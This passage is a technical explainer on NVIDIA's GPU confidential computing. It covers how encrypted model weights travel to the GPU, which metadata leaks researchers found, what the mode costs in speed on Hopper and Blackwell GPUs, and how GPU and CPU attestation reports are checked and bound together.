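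The number of fields returning a nonzero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall works, but it does not show that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The host needs some of them to manage the GPU, and Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain the purpose of each.

The zeros are also ambiguous, since a zero may come from a hidden register, an unused address or a visible register that contains zero. The scan only read registers, and the published results do not cover whether an operator can write to them, which may be more dangerous than being able to read them.

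### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

Suppose a company wants to run its secret model on a rented H100. The weights arrive on disk in encrypted form, and the confidential virtual machine decrypts them in its private memory once it has the key. NVIDIA's documents describe the rest of the journey:

1. The driver takes a block of weights and encrypts it with a key for one of the copy engines. It also calculates an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the encrypted block.
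2. It puts the encrypted block and the tag in a staging buffer, which lies in shared memory. The operator can read and change this memory.
3. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe.
4. It checks the tag. If anyone has changed the block, the check fails and the transfer stops with an error.
5. It decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into the protected region.

Kernels can then use the weights at full speed because the GPU does not need to decrypt them again. To return results, the copy engine encrypts them and the driver decrypts them inside the virtual machine.

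*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured transfers from the GPU back to the CPU. While 8.25 GiB moved, the encryption library decrypted 8.44 GiB in 17,505 calls, or about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the staging buffer. If weights are loaded onto the GPU in pieces of the same size, a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 GB of weights needs about 27,000 pieces.

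The operator sees all these pieces, but only as encrypted data. It can still see their number and timing, so it can estimate the size of the model.

### Why counters stop replay

An operator who can't read or change a message can still record it and send it again. This could, for instance, put an old version of some data back into GPU memory. Checking the tag alone would not reveal this because the old message's tag is valid.

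NVIDIA's encryption method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, prevents it by using a different number for every message, called an initialization vector (IV). The key K and the IV together produce a stream of random-looking bits S, and the method combines that stream with the plaintext P to get the ciphertext C:

C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

The symbol ⊕ means that each 1 in the stream flips the matching bit of the plaintext. The tag also depends on the IV.

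Both sides increase the IV by one after each message, and the receiver uses its own count rather than a number sent with the message. Suppose the driver sends a block as message 41. The copy engine decrypts it and moves on to 42. If the operator resends the recorded block, the engine checks it as message 42 and rejects it because the tag does not match. A missing or reordered message causes the same error.

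An IV must never repeat with the same key. If two messages P₁ and P₂ used the same stream, the operator could combine the two ciphertexts and the stream would cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

This reveals how the two plaintexts differ, and anyone who knows one of them can calculate the other. The driver and GPU therefore have to replace the key before the counter runs out.

NVIDIA warns in its 2025 release notes that a program can run out of IVs and crash. This suggests that only some of the IV's 96 bits count messages, because all 96 would allow about 8 × 10^28 values, enough for more than two thousand trillion years at a million messages a second. According to the same notes, automatic key replacement is unavailable on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Where the keys cannot change, NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine, which creates new ones. It also recommends this because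 an attacker who collects a very large amount of data encrypted with one key has a better chance of breaking it.

### What the operator can still see

The CPU and GPU exchange more than weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues identified six paths for this traffic and checked each for leaks, using driver versions 550 and 570.

| Path | What it carries | What the operator can see or change |
|---|---|---|
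| Commands to the GSP | management requests and replies | plaintext queue metadata, which the operator can also alter |
| Small transfers through the GSP | blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | timing, which separates large transfers from small ones |
| Fault reports | details of invalid memory accesses | a pointer that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | pages that move between CPU and GPU | the queue and completion signals of one set-up channel |
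| Scrubbing | orders to overwrite freed memory | the orders themselves, and alterable completion signals |
| CUDA programs | weights, prompts, kernels and their settings | unknown, because the code is closed |

None of the confirmed leaks exposed a prompt or a weight. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

The most serious leak is in the commands sent to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command's contents, but the queue around them stays in plaintext, so the operator can read each command's sequence number and how many slots it fills. These are sometimes enough to guess the command's type.

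The operator first has to find the queue in a virtual machine's memory, which the queue's layout makes easy. A table of 129 addresses lists where the parts of the queue are, and its first entry is the table's own address, so the operator can check the start of each 4 KB page until one contains that page's own address. For the 64 GB virtual machines in the study, this means checking at most about 17 million pages.

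The queue also contains pointers to the next command to read and the next slot to fill. The operator could change these pointers to make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in a different order. Gu and colleagues consider this a partial loss of integrity, though they do not describe a successful attack that uses it. They recommend encrypting the metadata too.

Small transfers leak some information about their size through their timing. The researchers recorded all 4,394 of them during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the operator could tell the two groups apart without decrypting anything. This reveals little, because the driver uses these transfers for its own bookkeeping and sends model weights through the copy engines.

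**Unified memory** moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically, so its driver constantly sends commands to the copy engines. SEC2 first uses signed commands to set up 16 pairs of protected channels. Later commands are encrypted, and their queues are inside the protected region. Only the first channel, which sets up the others, has an exposed queue. An operator could redirect it to a forged list of commands, but SEC2 should reject any command without a valid signature.

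**Scrubbing** overwrites memory after a program frees it. The driver writes and signs the commands, and SEC2 checks the signature before it erases anything, so the operator cannot change which memory it clears. But the driver does not encrypt the commands, so the operator can read them and see when scrubbing happens.

SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its completion signals are unprotected. An operator might forge a signal to make the driver treat memory as erased when it isn't. The practical danger seems small, because the freed memory can go only to another program in the same virtual machine. Before a different customer gets the GPU, a reset scrubs everything without relying on these signals. The driver also creates, but doesn't yet use, an encryption key for the scrubbing channel, so Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

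### The closed CUDA code

Gu and colleagues could observe least of the path that carries the most valuable data. On that path, CUDA's libraries handle user data and launch kernels, and NVIDIA does not publish their source code. The researchers confirmed that these libraries obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They could also observe calls to the encryption library by replacing it with a modified version.

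The paper then infers how the libraries should work, and labels all of this as speculation. Weights and kernel code are large, so they should travel through the copy engines as described above. Without confidential mode, the CPU writes a kernel's arguments and launch settings directly to the GPU. In confidential mode, the CPU should encrypt them and leave them in a staging buffer for the GPU to fetch. The command queues should be either in the protected region or encrypted.

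The evidence is stronger for the bulk data than for the rest. NVIDIA describes the same route, and the benchmark on Blackwell showed the library decrypting as much data as the GPU had sent. For arguments, launch settings and queues, customers can rely only on NVIDIA's statements. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe all communication between the CPU and GPU memory as encrypted, including commands and kernels. The plaintext queue on the GSP path shows that a general description like this can be accurate about the contents but omit the metadata.

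Even if the encryption were perfect, an operator watching the staging buffer could probably count the tokens returning to the CPU and estimate the length of an answer, as neighbouring tenants did with MIG. Gu and colleagues did not test this.

### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The firewall keeps the operator's software out of the protected region. Encrypting the memory would also protect the data from someone who probes the memory chips, but sources disagree about which GPUs do this.

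*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes the H100's memory as unprotected and states that the newer B100 encrypts its memory. NVIDIA's documents support the claim about the H100, which relies on firewalls and keeps data in the protected region in plaintext, but they do not confirm the claim about the B100. The 2025 release notes cover two kinds of Blackwell GPU, and state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory but do not state this for the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list memory encryption among Blackwell's new features either.

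The difference between the two cards makes sense given where their memory sits. The B200's high-bandwidth memory is inside the chip package, so probing it would require the kind of attack that NVIDIA excludes. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on the circuit board, so an attacker could reach the wires between them and the GPU. Until NVIDIA states otherwise, customers should assume that data in a B200's memory is unencrypted.

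### Models that need several GPUs

Many large models don't fit on one GPU, so some of their activations must cross NVLink. In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a plan to protect this traffic on Hopper. The sending GPU's copy engine would encrypt the data and write it to the unprotected part of the receiving GPU's memory, and the receiving engine would decrypt it into the protected region.

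NVIDIA later released a faster but weaker mode called Protected PCIe. It gives one confidential virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. It encrypts traffic with the CPU but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. According to its announcement, NVIDIA removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance.

No other tenant uses those links, so the remaining risk is that someone physically probes them. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a physical attack could expose the data, but NVLink is proprietary, so the equipment to record and decode its signals would be hard to obtain. That may deter a dishonest technician, but it is a weaker defence than encryption, and an operator with enough money could build the equipment.

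Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support took longer. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes listed support for only one per confidential virtual machine. A user in that thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300.

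The delay mattered for large models. DeepSeek R1 needs at least four B200s, so until that update nobody could run it on those GPUs in confidential mode without moving part of the model to the CPU. Models that need more than one server face another restriction, because NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets network cards read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode.

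For the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at close to normal speed.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | plaintext, behind a firewall | NVIDIA does not mention encryption; Chrapek and colleagues report it for the B100 | encrypted on the way to external memory |
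| Traffic between GPUs | plaintext | encrypted | not applicable with one GPU |
| GPUs per confidential virtual machine | one, or all eight in a server | up to eight | one, as of August 2025 |
| Link to the CPU | staging buffer | staging buffer; direct access planned | staging buffer |

### No confidential slices of a GPU

NVIDIA also planned to let several confidential tenants share a GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud showed a design in which each confidential virtual machine gets its own MIG partition, with extra hardware protection between the partitions. In 2023, Nertney also promised that confidential virtual machines would be able to use part of a GPU.

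By August 2025, NVIDIA's documents listed only whole GPUs as supported in confidential mode, and MPS did not work in that mode. This is expensive for a customer with a small model, who has to rent the entire chip, but it leaves no other tenants on the chip who could exploit MIG's side channels.

Some software adds its own limits. NVIDIA's Kubernetes tools require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode, according to the company's *Release Notes*. A virtual machine that uses more than one GPU has to take all of them. A cloud company that uses these tools therefore can't split a server's GPUs between customers who use confidential mode and customers who don't.

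### Direct access to private memory

Staging buffers are a workaround. The driver has to do all the encryption in software and copy the result to shared memory. Its programmers also have to decide which data needs protection, and they can easily miss some, as with the metadata that Gu and colleagues found in plaintext.

The planned replacement lets a trusted GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Both use the industry standards TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a device joins and leaves the protected area, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

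Before the GPU can access a virtual machine's private memory, a trusted component on the CPU side requests the GPU's identity and measurements and passes them to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. Once accepted, the GPU marks its requests as trusted, and the IOMMU lets it reach only that virtual machine's private memory. The hardware encrypts all traffic on the link, including queue metadata, so programmers no longer have to protect each item separately.

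Direct access lets a faulty or malicious GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory, which staging buffers prevent. The GPU therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base for everything in the virtual machine, including data that the customer never meant to send to the GPU.

NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of direct access, but this works only with matching software and a matching CPU. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the encryption. Gu and colleagues found that Hopper and Blackwell both still used only staging buffers with driver version 590. Linux added initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. The Blackwell benchmark from August 2026 also used staging buffers. Having a Blackwell GPU therefore doesn't guarantee direct access, and a customer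 who wants it would need to ask the cloud company whether it is switched on.

### Other vendors

Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as the first commercial confidential computing system for GPUs. AMD provides the CPU side of such a system through SEV-SNP and SEV-TIO, but Gu and colleagues name no commercial equivalent for AMD's own GPUs in their review of the field.

Earlier research systems show why it took a chip maker to build a confidential GPU. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but it could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, and did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Other systems avoided new hardware. Honeycomb (2023), for example, checks that each GPU program will behave safely before it runs.

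Researchers have also designed confidential modes for other AI chips, including intelligence processing units (IPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), whose hardware they could modify more easily. Several groups have designed them for GPUs attached to Arm processors. In 2023, Nertney listed Arm's confidential computing technology as one the H100 might work with, but the 2025 edition of NVIDIA's paper lists only Intel and AMD.

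## What confidential mode costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic, because kernels work on plaintext inside the protected region. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands across that region's boundary, since the CPU has to encrypt them, pass them through a staging buffer and often wait for the transfer to finish. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt what they send one another.

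Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, chained 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300 so the GPU could run them all without contacting the CPU. This took 7,029 milliseconds in normal mode and 7,038 in confidential mode, a difference of 0.1%. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, found that ordinary kernels on an H100 took 0.48% longer on average in confidential mode, while copy operations took 5.8 times as long. But unified memory, which moves pages automatically, made kernels about five times slower in normal mode and 189 times slower in confidential mode.

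### Paired tests on the B200

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, gives the most detailed figures, from tests in June 2026. They ran each workload twice on one server, with the same disks and GPUs, and changed only whether the CPU and GPU protections were on. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, though they also published large ones.

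| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The reported slowdown is 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and 30 to 40% for poorly configured systems. The rows use different models, so they give a range of slowdowns but don't isolate the effect of adding GPUs.

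### The price of a kernel submission

Each time the CPU tells the GPU to run a kernel, the driver sends a command. On one B200, sending this command took 3.45 microseconds (µs) in normal mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. Encryption accounts for very little of the added time of about 12 µs, since it used only 0.5% of CPU time while a model was generating text. On the H100, Yang and colleagues traced much of the delay to the CPU's side of the protection, because the confidential virtual machine has to call the hypervisor to set up shared memory.

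Twelve microseconds matter because decoding consists of many short kernels. Asad and Grunseid imitated a decoding step with a small program that had 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus a final one that scores the possible tokens. That makes 181 submissions, so the expected penalty is:

181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs

The step actually took 2,644 µs in normal mode and 6,358 µs in confidential mode:

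6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 µs

This is 20.5 µs per submission, well above 12 µs. Asad and Grunseid do not explain the difference, but they call 12 µs a minimum and report about 31 µs per launch when all eight GPUs belong to one confidential group.

The longer launch time is the most likely explanation. A CPU can submit the next kernel while the GPU runs the current one, so submissions slow the step only if they take longer than the computation, which needs about 2,500 µs here. At 15.7 µs each, 181 submissions would take 2,842 µs and, with good overlap, add only a few hundred microseconds to the step. At 31 µs each, they would take 5,611 µs, which is most of the measured step. The simple test therefore seems to understate how long a submission takes in a fuller program.

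### Recording the step as one graph

A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels once, and the GPU then replays the whole sequence on a single command. With the full decoding step in one graph, the B200 took 2,500 µs in normal mode and 2,589 µs in confidential mode. The graph cut the time by about 5% in normal mode and 59% in confidential mode, so the ratio of confidential to normal time fell from 2.41 to 1.04.

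Serving programs rarely capture a whole step in one graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step by Asad and Grunseid's count. In their test of Qwen3.5-9B with eight concurrent requests, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. They treat this 2.28-millisecond increase as confirmation of their overhead model, because 185 submissions at 12 µs each would add 2.22 milliseconds.

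Yin and Wang reached a different conclusion about vLLM on the B300. In their profile, 1,138 small copies to the GPU took 1,389 µs each instead of 32 µs and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. This is more direct evidence than a total that happens to match a count. But speed hardly improved when they changed vLLM to reuse memory for its copies or to combine some of them, so the copies may be where the program was waiting. Changing the scheduler, the part of vLLM that decides what the GPU does next, did help.

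### Waiting for each token

At the end of a decoding step, the GPU sends the chosen token back to the CPU. Serving programs normally copy the token in the background while they prepare the next step. In confidential mode, the same copy instruction makes the program wait until the copy is done, and the GPU sits idle.

This caused the 34 to 39% loss in the B200 tests, which ran Qwen3-8B on the serving program SGLang. With 64 concurrent requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, but it produced so many fewer tokens that energy per token rose about 29%. Asad and Grunseid nevertheless list energy use as unaffected.

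The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread so the scheduler can keep running. On one GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. A patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% as the load varied, but up to 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long answers.

Yin and Wang tried two remedies in vLLM on the B300:

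| vLLM setting | Requests at a time | Confidential mode, tokens per second | Normal mode with default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 128 | 3,550 | 4,522 |
| Background scheduling off | 128 | 4,104 | 4,522 |
| Default | 512 | 5,026 | 6,020 |
| Copy on a worker thread | 512 | 5,518 | 6,020 |

Turning off background scheduling takes one command-line option and recovered 57% of the lost speed. The worker thread closed about half of the gap at the higher load. These results come mostly from single runs because the researchers had limited time with the B300. The researchers work for Phala, another vendor of confidential computing.

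Low traffic makes the slowdown worse because there is less computation to overlap with the waiting. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) served the large model Kimi K2.6 with vLLM on eight B300s. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 118% with one request and by 49% with 32 requests and longer prompts. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, roughly tripled the overhead on a single GPU, to about 70%. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which serves models in confidential mode, so these high figures are unfavorable to their own product.

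### Traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs share a model's layers, each computes part of a result. They then add the parts together in an operation called an all-reduce, which happens in every layer. On four B200s, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18%. It slowed small writes more, raising the typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

Reducing communication can remove this slowdown in a way that better scheduling can't. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its speed across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight, so splitting the model further added little speed. Verma and Drean also found that using fewer GPUs preserved more of the normal speed at every load they compared.

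Confidential mode also slows long answers less than short ones. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed when generating 256 tokens and 1.1% when generating 2,048. Prefill sends a large amount of data between GPUs at once, while each decoding step sends little, so a longer answer spreads the prefill slowdown over more tokens.

GPUs exchange data throughout training. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13% longer with well-chosen settings and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic but not the communication. They attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic, but Verma and Drean's results cast doubt on that. Verma and Drean measured training slowdowns of 18 to 32%, and the slowdown was about as large on the H200, a Hopper GPU, as on the B300, a Blackwell GPU, even though Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. The fixed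 delay for a small exchange was also similar, at 9 to 13 µs on Hopper and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell. Some of the slowdown must therefore come from the way confidential mode sets up each exchange.

### Loading and swapping models

Transfers between CPU and GPU slow down the most. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured 55 GB per second in normal mode and 11 in confidential mode. In the B200 tests, only about one CPU core at a time encrypted data for each GPU, and adding threads did not help.

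A model that stays in GPU memory incurs this delay only once, when it loads. The 59 GiB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B would take about six seconds to transfer at 11 GB per second. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, and Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several GPU contexts in advance and loading through all of them.

Confidential mode slows a service each time it moves model weights onto the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched among three models as requests arrived. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41%. For a model too large for the GPU, which has to fetch weights from main memory as it runs, *PipeLLM* (2024) reports a throughput drop of up to 88.2%.

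### Other results on H100s and on CPUs

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that confidential mode added less than 7% overhead for most typical queries. Chrapek and colleagues later measured an overhead of 4 to 8% on a rented H100.

Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla Anonym found a larger slowdown on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). At a fixed rate of requests, confidential mode made users wait 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer for the first token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reduced total throughput by 15% and 17.5%, respectively. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so a test at low load would have overestimated its capacity. They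 advise reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

| Measurement | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed request rate | H100 | 15 to 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, switching models | H100 | 31 to 41% |
| NVIDIA, patched SGLang | B300 | 1 to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang, vLLM | B300 | 1 to 28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, no GPU | Intel CPU with TDX or SGX | under 10% |

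NVIDIA's figures support the claim that patched software keeps the speed loss in single digits. However, NVIDIA ran its baseline without an SGLang option for memory shared among GPUs. If that option would have made normal mode faster, the true loss is somewhat larger.

A CPU can also run a small model by itself inside a TEE, so no data has to cross a link to a GPU. The slowdown then comes mostly from encrypting main memory and running in a virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found that Llama 2 lost less than 10% of its throughput on a single Intel processor, under either TDX or the older SGX, which protects individual programs. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead to between 12 and 24% under TDX and as much as 230% under SGX, partly because neither reliably places data in the memory nearest the processor that needs it.

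GPUs are still much faster than CPUs. But at cloud prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when a 7-billion-parameter model handled one request at a time. The difference disappeared when it handled 128 at a time.

### Lost tools and functions

Confidential mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find these delays. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, stops tracing GPU activity to protect the data in memory. Yang and colleagues had to use the devtools setting to read performance counters. In production, engineers can measure the CPU side and overall speed, but can't see how long each kernel takes.

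NVIDIA also restricts the GPU's fine timers to guard against side channels, and the standard CUDA timer may even return a negative duration. Some AI software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. With unreliable timings, it may keep a slow one, which slows the model down. NVIDIA's patch for the kernel library FlashInfer uses a different GPU clock instead.

On Blackwell, a server also loses multicast in its NVLink switches, the function that lets the switch add up the GPUs' partial results and send the total to all of them. In Blackwell's confidential mode, the switch is not trusted with plaintext, so the GPUs have to exchange the partial results and add them up themselves. Verma and Drean give this as one reason why groups of Blackwell GPUs lose more speed than groups of Hopper GPUs, where the switch is trusted. Some fast kernels, even ones that barely use multicast, will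 not run without it until someone rewrites them.

Large services often run prefill and decoding on separate servers and send the KV cache from one to the other. Without direct network access to GPU memory, the cache has to pass through the CPUs and staging buffers of both servers. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such services harder to build, but did not measure the effect.

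## How a GPU proves its identity and state

A customer can check whether confidential mode is on by reading the GPU's attestation report. The report is more trustworthy than the operator's word because the GPU signs it with a key that the operator should not be able to extract.

### One key for the chip, another for its firmware

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every GPU during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key. Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the H100's reports and certificates, call the private key the device identity key.

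The GPU does not sign its reports with this key. At start-up, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, called the attestation key:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

A chip gets a different attestation key if its firmware changes. The device identity key signs a certificate that contains the new public key and an identifier for the firmware.

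The result is a chain of five certificates: the attestation certificate, the device identity certificate and three NVIDIA certificates, the last of which is the company's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver supplies the others.

### The verifier's checks in order

1. The verifier collects the certificate chain and checks every signature in it. It replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy, because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain.
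2. It asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has lost its validity, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
3. It sends the GPU a nonce, which is a fresh random value of 32 bytes, and receives a signed report that contains the same value.
4. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.
5. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card itself. It then downloads the matching Reference Integrity Manifests from NVIDIA.
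6. It checks the manifests' signatures and certificates, then compares the report's measurements with the values they allow.

The report has 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash, its size and a code for the type of measurement. The records cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA generates a manifest for each driver build and each VBIOS build. The driver and VBIOS manifests cover different records, and the verifier also checks that they do not overlap.

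NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result of each check as a separate field, so a customer can see which one failed.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain leads to the verifier's copy of NVIDIA's root | a counterfeit GPU, or software that imitates one |
| No certificate revoked | a GPU or manifest whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn |
| Nonce matches | an old report that the operator recorded |
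| Report signature is valid | changes to the report on its way to the verifier |
| Firmware identifier matches the certificate | an attestation key that belongs to other firmware |
| Manifest signature is valid | false reference measurements |
| Measurements match | altered firmware or settings |
| Secure boot on, debugging off | a genuine GPU in an unsafe state |

The revocation check matters more than usual for GPUs. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the device certificates expire at the end of 9999, so NVIDIA must revoke a compromised GPU's certificate rather than wait for it to expire. The manifests' certificates in the same sample expire in 2027. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning that the customer has to interpret.

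A valid signature does not guarantee that the measurements match. In another of Intel's samples, a GPU has a valid certificate and signature, but its measurements fail the comparison because the manifest versions don't match. It is a real NVIDIA chip in an unexpected state, and Intel suggests the customer might take it offline.

When all the measurements match, the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. That firmware may still be old and have known flaws, so customers also need to choose which versions to allow (see the next section).

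### Checking locally or asking NVIDIA

A customer can run the checks with NVIDIA's verifier software or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The service performs the same comparison and returns the results in a signed token.

"Local" verification still depends on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's manifest and revocation services among the components. NVIDIA's *Integration Options*, however, says the local option has no network dependencies after set-up and recommends it for isolated networks. Customers whose machines have no outside connection can apply for Trust Outpost, a product described in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* that keeps copies of the manifests and revocation data on site. A revocation issued after the copies were last updated could go unnoticed.

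| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | software that the customer runs | NVIDIA |
| What the customer must trust | NVIDIA's certificates, manifests and revocation answers, and the machine that runs the verifier | the same NVIDIA services, plus NRAS and its signing key |
| What the customer receives | a result from its own software | a token with NVIDIA's signature |
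| What NVIDIA can learn | which certificates the verifier asks about | IP address and the GPU's unique identity |

NVIDIA rates its remote service, NRAS, as more secure than the local verifier in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Whether that is true depends on where the local verifier runs. NVIDIA's local verifier both collects and checks the evidence, so it normally runs inside the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A customer elsewhere then has to trust that virtual machine to report the result accurately. With NRAS, the customer can check NVIDIA's signature on the token, and the operator cannot change a failure into a pass.

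If a customer controls the machine that runs the verifier, NRAS mostly adds another service to trust. The added risk is small because NVIDIA already signs the firmware and the reference measurements, so a local check would give no more protection if NVIDIA were dishonest or lost control of its signing keys. NVIDIA says NRAS runs in an attested enclave, a protected area like a TEE.

The service's availability is a more practical concern, because an outage at NVIDIA can keep a model offline if the model can start only after attestation. Intel warns that users without an NRAS access key get no guaranteed level of service and may have their requests slowed down. NVIDIA (2025) offers its free research version "AS-IS", without enterprise support.

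### Why the GPU's report is not enough

The GPU's attestation report does not show what kind of machine is using the GPU. If the driver runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can read the driver's session keys, the prompts and the weights from main memory.

The report also does not cover the driver, although NVIDIA's manifests refer to "driver" measurements. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer loaded a modified driver and found that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A malicious driver could therefore send the session keys to the operator while the GPU still passed attestation.

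The CPU's report has to fill both gaps. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with Intel TDX. The confidential virtual machine first gets a local report from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages such machines. A separate program, the Quoting Enclave, then signs this report to produce a "quote" that people outside the machine can check. AMD's SEV-SNP follows a similar pattern.

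| Field in the TDX quote | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | measurement of the TDX module |
| MRTD | the virtual machine's initial contents, mainly its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | software measured later, such as the operating-system kernel |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine chooses |

These measurements cover the GPU driver only if they extend to the disk it loads from. One way to extend them is with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes. If the measured start-up settings include the tree's top hash, any change to the driver on disk will cause a mismatch.

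### Ways to join the two reports

Two valid reports can come from different machines. An operator might show the customer one report from a real confidential virtual machine and another from a GPU that the virtual machine is not using. The customer therefore needs a binding between the two reports that shows the virtual machine is using that GPU.

The simplest method is to put the same nonce in both reports. This shows that both are new, but an operator can forward the nonce to another machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard attestation cannot detect such relaying, which a later section covers.

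In better methods, the CPU's report identifies the software inside the confidential virtual machine, and that software then checks the GPU. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the GPU signs its firmware measurement together with values from the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The driver checks the signature and uses those values to agree on the session key. An impostor could forward the genuine GPU's message but couldn't work out the key, so it couldn't read what the driver sends next. The signature also prevents the impersonation that the key exchange alone would allow.

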